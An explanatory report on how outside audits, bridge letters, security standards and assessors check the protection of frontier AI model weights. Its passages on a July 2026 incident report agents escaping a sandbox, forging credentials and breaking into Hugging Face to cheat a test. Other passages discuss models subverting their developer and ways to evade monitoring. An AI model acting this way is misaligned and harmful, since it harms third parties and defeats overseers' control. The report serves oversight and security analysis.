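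The company can also publish full reports more often. Foster-Key and Behl recommend an interim report or an earlier audit when a letter would have to cover too long a period. In an undated post, Microsoft announced quarterly reports for Azure and said it expected them to dramatically reduce customers' need for bridge letters. Its documentation describes two reports a year, each covering 12 months. If each report takes six weeks to produce, the period tested in the latest available report ended at most seven and a half months ago. The maximum would be four and a half months with quarterly reports and thirteen and a half with yearly ones.

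### Two letters OpenAI might have signed

OpenAI's SOC 2 dates and an incident in July 2026 show how much a truthful letter can leave out. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists an earlier Type 2 report covering January 1 to June 30, 2025, and the latest one covering July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. The two letters discussed here, signed on July 15 and September 30, are hypothetical. The incident was not a theft of weights, and the research systems involved may fall outside the SOC 2 report, whose scope OpenAI defines by product in *Product compliance status* (2026).

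OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents, models that act on computers by themselves, were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. On July 15, OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in. It received an alert about its own systems on July 19, connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and disclosed its role on July 21.

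OpenAI did know about an earlier problem by July 15. In its technical report on the incident, the company dates the first compromise to June 26, when agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, a store of software packages in the research environment. Staff found evidence of this on July 5 and took the store offline. OpenAI did not yet understand what the episode meant for its ability to contain the agents, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

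The auditor's report on the year to June 30 had probably not appeared by July 15. A letter that started from the earlier report's end date, June 30, 2025, would have covered 380 days. A more plausible letter would have cited the audit period that had just ended and covered the 15 days since. In that letter, management could not truthfully have written that OpenAI had suffered no security incidents in July, because of the discovery on July 5. It could honestly have written that it knew of no attack by its models on another company, but this would have given a false impression of the facts. It could probably also have written that it knew of no incident affecting customers' data or the availability of its products, and OpenAI's later investigation supported that.

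On July 15, the date of this hypothetical letter, the agents still had access to OpenAI's systems. They had taken a signing key and forged new administrator credentials for Artifactory on July 13, and they gained control of a research cluster on July 19. The key still worked on July 15 and the intrusion had not been detected, so even an honest letter would have missed it.

The words "our knowledge" also leave unclear whose knowledge the letter describes. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff investigating an alert linked the activity to the cybersecurity test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks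 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. An executive who asked only those leaders could have signed a statement that an engineer on the internal team would have objected to.

By September 30, 92 days after the audit period ended, management knew far more. OpenAI (2026) had published its first account on July 21, and the technical report followed on August 26. A denial of any known attack by its models would now be a lie, although the narrower statement about customers' data might still be true. A candid letter would describe the July incident and anything serious that had happened since, and state whether the affected systems fell within the SOC 2 report. It would also list the changes to controls, which included removing Artifactory from OpenAI's research workloads and requiring monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models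 in many tests.

Practitioners disagree about whether a letter is suitable after changes on that scale. Drata and CompliancePoint expect management to describe the changes in the letter, while Foster-Key and Behl advise against using a letter if important controls have changed. The stricter advice makes more sense for controls that protect weights, because the auditor has never tested the new controls.

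OpenAI obtained outside evidence about part of this period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident, but only for July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis is far better evidence about the agents' behaviour in those seven days than any letter could be, but it does not cover the June compromise of Artifactory or the takeover of the research cluster on July 19.

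### What an honest letter can rule out

A clean letter from an honest company means that the company has not noticed a theft. How reassuring that is depends on what share of thefts the company would notice. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance of someone stealing the weights in a given quarter, and that the company would detect 30 per cent of thefts before signing. Out of 1,000 such quarters, 20 include a theft. The company detects and discloses six of these thefts, and signs clean letters for the other 994 quarters, 14 of which include a theft. A clean letter therefore reduces the reader's estimate of the chance of a theft that quarter from 2 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. If the company would detect 90 per cent of thefts, a clean letter reduces the estimate to about 0.2 per cent.

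Both companies would send the same letter. The first figure is probably more accurate for the most capable attackers, if RAND is right about how long their intrusions go unnoticed.

A company can also fail to notice that a control has stopped working. OpenAI reported on its status page that, after a change in November 2025, one of its services stopped publishing some audit logs for its API, the interface through which software uses its models. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI learned of the problem from customers in February 2026. Had management signed a letter on December 31, 2025, it could have stated in good faith that, to its knowledge, its logging worked. A company that loses logs without noticing also loses some of the evidence it would need to detect a theft of weights, although this incident was unrelated to any such theft.

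The letter gives the customer a dated statement from a named executive. Before signing, a careful executive will ask the security team what has gone wrong since the audit, and may learn of a problem the engineers would otherwise have kept to themselves. If management is later found to have known of a breach and denied it, the customer can show the letter to a court or regulator. The next Type 2 audit often covers the same months, so an auditor may test what management claimed. For a letter covering July to September 2026, that could take until the second half of 2027 if OpenAI keeps to yearly audit periods.

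The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" protects an executive who signs the letter and is honestly mistaken. A customer can make the statement more informative by asking, before accepting the letter, which logs the executive's staff checked, up to what date, and whether those logs covered every system that held a copy of the weights.

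## What the present audits of AI developers cover

A bridge letter extends an earlier report, so it covers model weights only if that report did. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of their audits for business customers, who mostly want to know what happens to their own files and messages.

### Certificates for products

OpenAI's list is more detailed. Its table, updated on July 28, 2026, shows which of eight business products are covered by SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, a related standard on managing personal information. All three cover six of the products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the API Platform. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a service for running voice and chat agents, are each covered by two of them. Separate government versions of ChatGPT and the API are also covered by FedRAMP, the US federal scheme for approving cloud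 services.

The table lists only things a customer can buy. It has no entry for the clusters that train new models, the systems researchers use or the places where OpenAI keeps its weights. The auditors may still have considered these, because some controls protect everything a company runs. A rule about closing the accounts of departing staff, for example, would probably apply to research systems as well as to ChatGPT.

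OpenAI's *Security & privacy* adds that the SOC 2 examination covered four of the five categories, including confidentiality. That is mildly encouraging, since a company is allowed to leave confidentiality out. But OpenAI says the examination was of its API and ChatGPT business services.

Only one of OpenAI's accreditations, ISO/IEC 42001, mentions models in its description. OpenAI says this accreditation, which is for AI management systems, covers its "consumer and business AI products and models". The standard deals with how a company organises its work on AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the company assesses them. A certificate is some evidence that OpenAI has a process for considering such risks, but it doesn't establish that anyone tested the security of the weights.

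Some of the accreditations involve less outside checking than they appear to. OpenAI writes that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its API and business products at Level 1, but the badge further down the page labels Level 1 a self-assessment.

Anthropic has a shorter list for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. It lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and readers can request copies through its Trust Portal. The list has no dates, so it doesn't show how old the latest Type 2 report is.

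Anthropic (2025) announced on January 13, 2025, that Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate would expire around January 2028. Anthropic described the certification as independent validation of its framework for identifying and reducing AI risks. Its examples include testing that systems behave as intended, openness towards users and clear lines of responsibility. Security appears once in the announcement, in a phrase about developing AI in an "ethical, secure and accountable manner".

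| Developer | Standard | Coverage the developer describes | Date the developer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | The API and ChatGPT business products | Year to June 30, 2026 |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 | Business products, including the API | Product table updated July 28, 2026 |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business products and models | None |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 | Commercial products | None |
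| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001 | Commercial products | None |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | The AI management system | Announced January 13, 2025 |

### Which copies of the weights an auditor would see

A server has to load a model's weights to answer a customer's request, so an auditor who examines the infrastructure behind an API probably examines some machines that hold a copy. Controls on who can log in to those machines help protect the weights from theft, as well as protecting customers' data.

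But the copies on those machines are of models the company already sells. A developer also has unreleased models, checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and any copies researchers made for experiments. A thief might value an unreleased model most. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public descriptions do not make clear whether their SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits cover the systems that hold these other copies.

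An AI developer's customers can check its SOC 2 report, which should make clear whether the audited system includes the training clusters and whether the auditor sampled their access logs. Researchers and foreign governments usually don't have access to the report.

Newer guidance covers training systems too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year and ask the auditor to confirm that its scope includes training environments, data pipelines and the servers that run the finished model. They also ask whether the company has defined which changes, such as retraining a model, should trigger another audit. A company that followed this advice would be audited after those changes as well as at least once a year.

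The guidelines also describe how to check that a company's list of models is complete. The auditor compares the list with records that include the logs of training jobs. If a training job produced a model that isn't on the list, the auditor has found weights that the company's other controls may have missed. This could catch a forgotten model, though a plain copy of a listed model on a test server would not appear in the training logs.

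In one test in the guidelines that explicitly mentions weights, the auditor should verify that the company digitally signs its weights and checkpoints and validates them before deployment. Signatures can show whether someone has altered a file, but not whether someone has copied it, because the copy has the same valid signature as the original.

According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, including those used for training. The draft offers recommendations, but auditors can't yet certify that a company meets them.

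### RAND's requirements for SL3

Until recently, a company that wanted an audit against RAND's Security Levels would have had to write the detailed requirements itself. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, provides these requirements for the middle level, which is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. It proposes 262 controls against 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a company could put the controls in place step by step within six to twelve months.

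The researchers adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US government agencies and their contractors use. This should help auditors, many of whom know the catalogue. It also makes the requirements narrower than SOC 2's 33 broad security criteria. Two companies claiming to meet SL3's 262 requirements would therefore have much more in common than two companies with SOC 2 reports, although the larger number doesn't mean that SL3 is eight times as strict.

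Companies have had little time to act on the proposal. By RAND's estimate, a company that began work on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. If an auditor then tested six months of operation and took six weeks to write the report, the first opinion on whether the controls worked would appear between October 2027 and April 2028. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists SL3 among the certifications on its public pages.

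Some controls written for weights are ordinary security practice. A separate guide from RAND recommends encrypting the weights and limiting access to staff whose role requires it. A SOC 2 auditor could already test both as routine access controls, provided the company had included the systems that store the weights in the scope of the examination.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is also based on the NIST catalogue but deals with attacks by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force produced the draft. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the task force as a project inside a US non-profit. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In the draft, it thanks the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing, but notes that the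 people thanked don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

The draft's central idea is a weight enclave, a group of machines inside a single building that hold the weights and run only approved software. A wider research network outside the enclaves has no connection to the internet. Researchers who need to move more data out of an enclave than its limit allows must carry it on encrypted disks. The draft also says that two people should authorise operations on the weights, and that at least one of them must have the highest of five staff clearance levels. The company should enforce this technically, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

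Many NIST controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in, and the draft fills some of them. For example, it sets the interval for rescreening staff at 18 months for the lowest clearance and 13 months for the highest. It leaves other blanks open, including how often an organisation must run the tests that NIST's control on exfiltration requires. A company could therefore comply by trying to smuggle data out of its own enclave every night or only once every three years.

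Under the draft, companies should account for the bandwidth leaving each enclave, look for unusual traffic patterns and for data hidden in ordinary-looking files, and watch staff more closely the more access they have. They should also check continuously that the chips in an enclave are running approved code, and keep a tamper-evident log, which reveals any later change to its entries. The draft covers this requirement in one sentence, which doesn't specify who should read the log or how long the company should keep it.

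It has even less on outside assessment. None of its 43 controls comes from the NIST families on assessment and on audit records. This is partly because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A later version will build on existing government baselines for highly sensitive systems, which would probably supply many of the missing controls.

For the buildings, though, the draft does name an assessor. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the facility meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A sceptical outsider has good reason to ask the same question, because a signature from the company's security chief is the kind of evidence that a bridge letter already provides.

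### A cap on outgoing data compared with SOC 2

The SL5 control on exfiltration closely resembles the SOC 2 criterion on moving and removing information. METR met the SOC 2 criterion with encryption and device management, whereas the SL5 draft specifies hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

| Question | SOC 2 criterion on moving information | SL5 draft control on exfiltration |
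|---|---|---|
| What must the company do? | Restrict movement to authorised people and processes | Prevent exfiltration, with a physical cap on the rate of outgoing data |
| What happens if a thief uses an administrator's stolen password? | He appears to be authorised | The cap slows him like anyone else |
| What would count as a failure? | Someone without authorisation could move the data | Data left faster than the cap allows |
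| How often must someone test it? | Across the audit period, for a Type 2 report | At an interval the company chooses |
| Does the text set a maximum rate? | No | No, the company sets it according to the size of the model and the threat |

The cap is useful to auditors because they can test it without judging anyone's intentions, by trying to send a large file out of the enclave and measuring the transfer speed. If the cap is in hardware that nobody can reconfigure remotely, a test in March is also better evidence that the cap still works in July than a test of a software setting would be, although somebody could still replace the device or run a cable around it.

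A record of outbound traffic provides rare evidence that nobody has taken the weights. Suppose that the weights fill two terabytes and that reliable counters show only 300 gigabytes leaving the enclave all year. Someone could have sent out a full copy over the network only by first shrinking the file by at least 85 per cent. A stolen disk would not appear in the count, so the auditor would still need to check the physical controls.

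The method depends on the weights being much larger than the legitimate traffic. A busy model might send out more than two terabytes of ordinary answers in a year, and the yearly total then couldn't show whether the weights had also left. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this limit and ask for other controls in such cases. They also suggest reducing the traffic, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

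A company could adopt such a cap today and list it in its SOC 2 report, where the auditor would have to test it.

### Who checks the promises in safety frameworks

Developers also make promises about weights in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that all except that of Naver, a South Korean company, cover weight security. METR noted that developers generally commit to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous. Several of the frameworks have changed since.

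All twelve policies also address accountability, which METR describes as intentions to explore mechanisms such as oversight by boards or third parties. Such an intention is much weaker than a contract with an auditor to test the controls protecting model weights every year and publish the findings.

METR does much of the published outside review, but it looks mainly at what models can do and whether developers could lose control of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists risk assessment exercises in February to March and August to October 2026, separate reviews of developers' own risk assessments, and evaluations of individual models. Three consecutive evaluations of OpenAI models appeared in August 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, 104 and 219 days apart, so they don't follow a yearly timetable.

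In its June evaluation, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through the API, including a version without some of its safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access would not let METR see how many copies of the weights existed or who could reach them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account.

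By "third-party assessments", AI companies often mean evaluations of their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to claims about safety capabilities and mitigations. A reader who sees "independent" in a developer's safety report should therefore check whether the outsider examined the model's behaviour or the security of the machines that store it.

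### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI wrote that the initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Alignment here means that a model does what its developers intend.

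Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company. The team will assess whether training rewarded this behaviour, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. The scope of a further METR assessment, covering the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, had not yet been agreed. Transluce will spend about six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both organisations intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings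 of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

None of these descriptions includes the security of the weights. Apollo's question about attempted subversion comes closest, since a model that tried to copy its own weights out of OpenAI would presumably count. But the question covers only attempts by the models, not those by a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest engineer.

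The terms would also make a security audit difficult. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine training code, data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company chooses which employees the assessors may speak to, and it may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The security exception would likely cover details of how OpenAI protects its weights, which an auditor of weight security would need.

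Apollo secured some protection against a misleading result. According to thezvi, it will publish two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told the team. A similar rule would be useful in a security audit because readers could at least learn which systems the auditor had not seen.

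Critics consider the arrangement too weak to meet Altman's promise. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects to OpenAI's influence over what the assessors see and whom they meet. It contrasts the terms with METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, recalled asking colleagues why they were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

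Security is also an argument for limiting access, because an assessor who can reach checkpoints might steal them, or a thief might use the assessor's laptop to do so. Thezvi quotes OpenAI as wanting to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. The SL5 draft offers one way to do this, by letting people query a model from outside the enclave without being able to copy the weights. That would suit an assessor who studies the model's behaviour, but an assessor of weight security would have to examine the enclave itself.

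The assessors will be present for weeks or months, so they can see how staff behave day to day, while an annual auditor has to reconstruct most of the year from records. METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much shorter. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had two days on site at first and six in total, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

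Anthropic announced its own arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access, which goes further than OpenAI's terms. They could in principle use that access to examine how Anthropic protects its weights, but NPR doesn't report that anyone has asked them to. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's own sales. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict of interest.

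### What laws and public pledges will add

NPR reported that no law currently requires outside evaluations of AI models. The European Union's AI Act recommends them for large developers but doesn't require them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on publication. METR's comparison of frameworks quotes the law as requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, and the developer itself must review the framework at least once a year.

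SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but as passed, the law counts the exfiltration of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen may therefore have no duty under this provision to report the theft if it caused no physical harm.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to help them comply with the AI Act, is stricter on this point. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of becoming aware of it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident. A relying party would learn much more from such a prompt report than from waiting for the next audit, provided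 that the company noticed the theft and the authority passed on the news.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and alignment, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The commitments NPR describes set no interval between assessments and include no specific promise about model weights.

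OpenAI has begun to count its new assessments towards this pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the four assessors' work supports its commitments under the accord. On that reading, a company can make progress on its promise of independent assessment without any outsider examining how it protects its weights.

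## How the audit interval compares with the speed of change and theft

Even if an annual audit covered every system that held a copy of the weights, a control could fail and start working again, or a thief could steal the weights, between audits. How much this matters depends on how long a theft takes, how long a lapse lasts and how soon somebody checks. The examples here use invented round numbers for a rough comparison and assume that the weights take up two terabytes.

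### How long a theft takes

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can move it in about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes 18.5 days.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy two terabytes | Data that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 108 terabytes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 10.8 terabytes |
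| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 108 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 10.8 gigabytes |

These times cover only the copying. An intruder may need weeks or months beforehand to get in and find the weights, and may have to share the connection with other traffic. But at a gigabit per second, a thief who starts at midnight finishes before most of the staff arrive, and no realistic audit schedule would catch the theft in progress.

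A developer can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such limits, called egress bandwidth controls, which the company introduced with the release of Claude Opus 4 on the secure systems that hold the model's weights. Like the cap in the SL5 draft, these limits rely on the weights being large. Anthropic's shorter announcement adds that the company's security systems can block outgoing traffic when an unusual volume suggests a theft.

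Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its other security. That was still a goal in May 2025. Anthropic didn't disclose the limits, so outsiders can't work out whether they add hours or weeks to a theft. To set them, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and it reports that this has already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

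### Why somebody has to be watching

Slowing a theft gives the defender more time to stop it, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic. Suppose a security team reviews outgoing traffic once a day and has a 10 per cent chance of recognising a theft in progress at each review. If transfers are limited to 10 megabits per second, at least 18 reviews take place during the theft, and the team has about an 85 per cent chance of stopping it before it finishes. At a gigabit per second, there is less than a one in five chance that even one review takes place during the theft, so the team's chance of stopping it is under 2 per cent. If nobody reviews the traffic, the lower limit only delays the end of the theft by two and a half weeks.

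The 85 per cent figure is optimistic because it depends on each review having an independent chance of detecting the theft. If the thief disguises the weights as ordinary answers to customers and the team's software can't tell the difference, the eighteenth review will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

Anthropic combined its limits with automated alerts, monitoring for intruders on its network, and honeypots, which are decoys that no employee has a reason to touch. Anyone who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These requirements leave fewer legitimate accesses for the security team to watch.

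The limit also has to apply to the building's total outgoing bandwidth. If a building has ten outgoing connections, each limited to 10 megabits per second, a thief who uses all ten needs 1.9 days instead of 18.5. A single exempt connection at a gigabit per second cuts the time to 4.4 hours. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work it still had to do, but didn't say whether any of them affected the bandwidth limits.

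The experts RAND interviewed were in "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and possible without much disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Much may depend on how the model is used. If customers' answers need 100 megabits per second, the limit can't be lower than that, and a thief who could use all that capacity would need only 1.9 days to steal the weights. A research system that sends out almost nothing can have a much stricter limit.

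Anthropic's new protections were also not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Those employees may not need to send the weights over the network if they can leave with a disk that holds them.

### The chance that a visit coincides with a lapse

A lapse in a control usually lasts longer than 4.4 hours, so an auditor has a better chance of arriving during one. If visits happen every T days and a lapse of d days (d ≤ T) begins at a random time, the chance that a visit falls within the lapse is d/T. For a ten-day lapse, the chance is 2.7 per cent (10/365) with yearly visits and 33 per cent with visits every 30 days.

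The formula assumes that the timing of the lapse is unrelated to the timing of the visits. That is reasonable for a faulty software update, but not for a manager who waits until the auditor has left before switching off an inconvenient approval step. If he knows the dates, he can keep the step off for ten days every month and always have it back on when an auditor visits.

A thief cannot plan around audits that come at random times. Suppose an auditor visits at random times, on average twelve times a year. The expected number of visits in any ten days is 12 × 10/365, or about 0.33. The chance of no visit is e^(-0.33), about 72 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 28 per cent.

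| Schedule | Ten-day lapse at a random time | Ten-day lapse timed to avoid known visits | Copying that takes 4.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year, on a known date | 2.7 per cent | 0 | 0.05 per cent |
| Every 30 days, on known dates | 33 per cent | 0 | 0.6 per cent |
| At random, averaging twelve a year | 28 per cent | 28 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

Random visits are slightly less likely than regular ones to catch accidental lapses, because two of them may fall in the same week and leave a long gap afterwards. That disadvantage seems small compared with the benefit of keeping the 28 per cent chance of catching someone who is trying to avoid the visits. Even so, the auditor would have to make about 84 random visits a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a ten-day lapse.

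The auditor also has to notice the lapse while she is there. If she spends the day on staff training records, she can visit in the middle of a ten-day failure of the approval system and miss it. A short visit that always includes an attempt to open the weights with only one approval would be more useful than a long visit that might omit this test.

### When a review of past records finds the lapse

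A Type 2 audit can find a lapse that began and ended between visits, because the auditor samples records from the whole period. If staff open the weights equally often all year, a random sample of 25 accesses has roughly a 50 per cent chance of including at least one from a ten-day lapse, compared with a 2.7 per cent chance that a yearly visit falls during the lapse.

The auditor discovers missing approvals late. With yearly reports, a lapse at a random time comes on average six months before the end of the audit period. If the report takes another two months, its readers learn of the lapse eight months after it happened, on average, or fourteen months after if it happened on the first day of the period. The company may hear sooner, since the auditor will probably ask about the missing approvals during testing.

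Quarterly reports with the same two-month delay would reduce the average wait to three and a half months. Monthly reports would reduce it only to two and a half, because the delay accounts for two of those months. To inform customers sooner, a company would have to shorten the time it takes to write each report as well as the interval between reports.

Either way, the review comes too late to stop a theft. If someone copied the weights during the lapse, the thief will have had them for eight months, on average, by the time a reader learns that the control was off.

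### How confidence in fifty controls decays

The auditor's conclusion also gets less reliable as it ages. Suppose the weights are protected only while fifty controls all work, and all fifty are working on the last day of the audit period. If each control independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing over the next year, the chance that none fails is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent.

| Time since the end of the audit period | Chance that no control has failed |
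|---|---|
| 1 month | 92 per cent |
| 2 months, when the report appears | 85 per cent |
| 3 months | 78 per cent |
| 6 months | 60 per cent |
| 12 months | 36 per cent |
| 14 months, when the next report appears | 31 per cent |

On these assumptions, a customer who reads the report on the day it is published should be only 85 per cent confident that none of the fifty controls has failed. Each control is very reliable on its own, but confidence is lower for the whole set because all fifty must work.

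The assumption that controls fail independently is doubtful. Several may rely on the same login system, administrator or data centre, so one mistake could disable all of them. In the extreme case where all fifty fail together or not at all, the chance of a year without a failure is 98 per cent. Shared causes therefore make a year without failures more likely, but they also mean that many controls can fail at once.

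Treating every control as indispensable is also too pessimistic. RAND's scale requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one layer can fail without exposing the weights. Suppose the fifty controls form 25 pairs, each pair guards one route to the weights, and either control in a pair can block its route alone. If all the controls fail independently, the chance that every route is still blocked at the end of the year is about 99 per cent. If the two controls in each pair always fail together, it falls to about 60 per cent. An auditor who tests each control separately could get the same results in both cases, so she should also ask what the two controls in a pair have in common.

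A skilled attacker can cause both controls in a pair to fail together. RAND warns that modest layered defences may not stop someone with many zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. It also says that stronger defences on one route don't make up for a gap on another, so even with paired controls, the defences on all 25 routes have to hold.

### What repair changes

The figure of 36 per cent does not account for repairs. With fifty controls and a 2 per cent yearly failure rate, about one control fails each year. If the company finds and repairs each failure within ten days, the chance that all fifty are working on a randomly chosen day is about 97 per cent. If each failure lasts eight months because the company learns of it only from the audit report, the chance is about 51 per cent.

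This is a strong argument for finding failures quickly, and Anthropic planned to discover and treat risks sooner after they appear. But repair doesn't change the chance that the company got through the year without a failure, which is still 36 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is relevant to whether the controls work today, but an outsider judging whether anyone has taken the weights also has to consider the ten days when a control was off.

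Most lapses probably pass without a theft, because a thief has to make an attempt while the control is off. A capable thief who makes one attempt at a random time has about a 3 per cent chance of finding a control off at the company that repairs failures in ten days, and about a 49 per cent chance at the one that takes eight months. An insider who hears that a control is off can improve on those odds by acting before it is repaired.

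### How long intruders go unnoticed

There is better evidence about dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers attacks that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained jobs as IT workers under false pretences. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that gives intruders continuing access, averaged 393 days.

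The figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigation across more than 16 industries, but the companies are not a random sample. Mandiant investigates only intrusions that someone has discovered, so its figures leave out intruders nobody ever notices, and the true dwell times for the most skilled attackers are probably longer. The overall median also includes ransomware, where the attackers often announce themselves to demand payment, so the espionage figure is a better guide to a quiet theft of weights. However, most of the victims were not AI developers, and the intruders may have wanted something other than a large file.

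In 14 days, an intruder could copy the two-terabyte file about 75 times at a gigabit per second, or about three quarters of it at 10 megabits per second. To stop him from finishing a copy within 122 days, the limit would have to be about 1.5 megabits per second. For 393 days, it would have to be about half a megabit per second. These figures are cautious, because an intruder doesn't start copying on his first day and a large transfer might expose him. But they suggest that a limit based on the typical intrusion could be much too high to protect against espionage.

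A yearly audit has about a 4 per cent chance of falling within a 14-day intrusion and a 33 per cent chance of falling within a 122-day one. A 393-day intrusion is certain to overlap with at least one audit. But the audit may still miss it, because intruders who stay that long often do so by hiding in equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor, such as the devices that connect an office to the internet, and by using real employees' passwords. An auditor checking signatures on access requests could spend two weeks in the same network as the intruder and see nothing unusual.

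A later review of the records may not help either. Mandiant describes keeping logs for 90 days as standard, so after a 393-day intrusion, the logs from the first 303 days are gone. Some intruders also delete logs. Mandiant warns that a company that can't establish what the intruders did may have to assume the worst and disclose it. For weights, that would mean telling customers that someone may have a copy and that the company can't find out.

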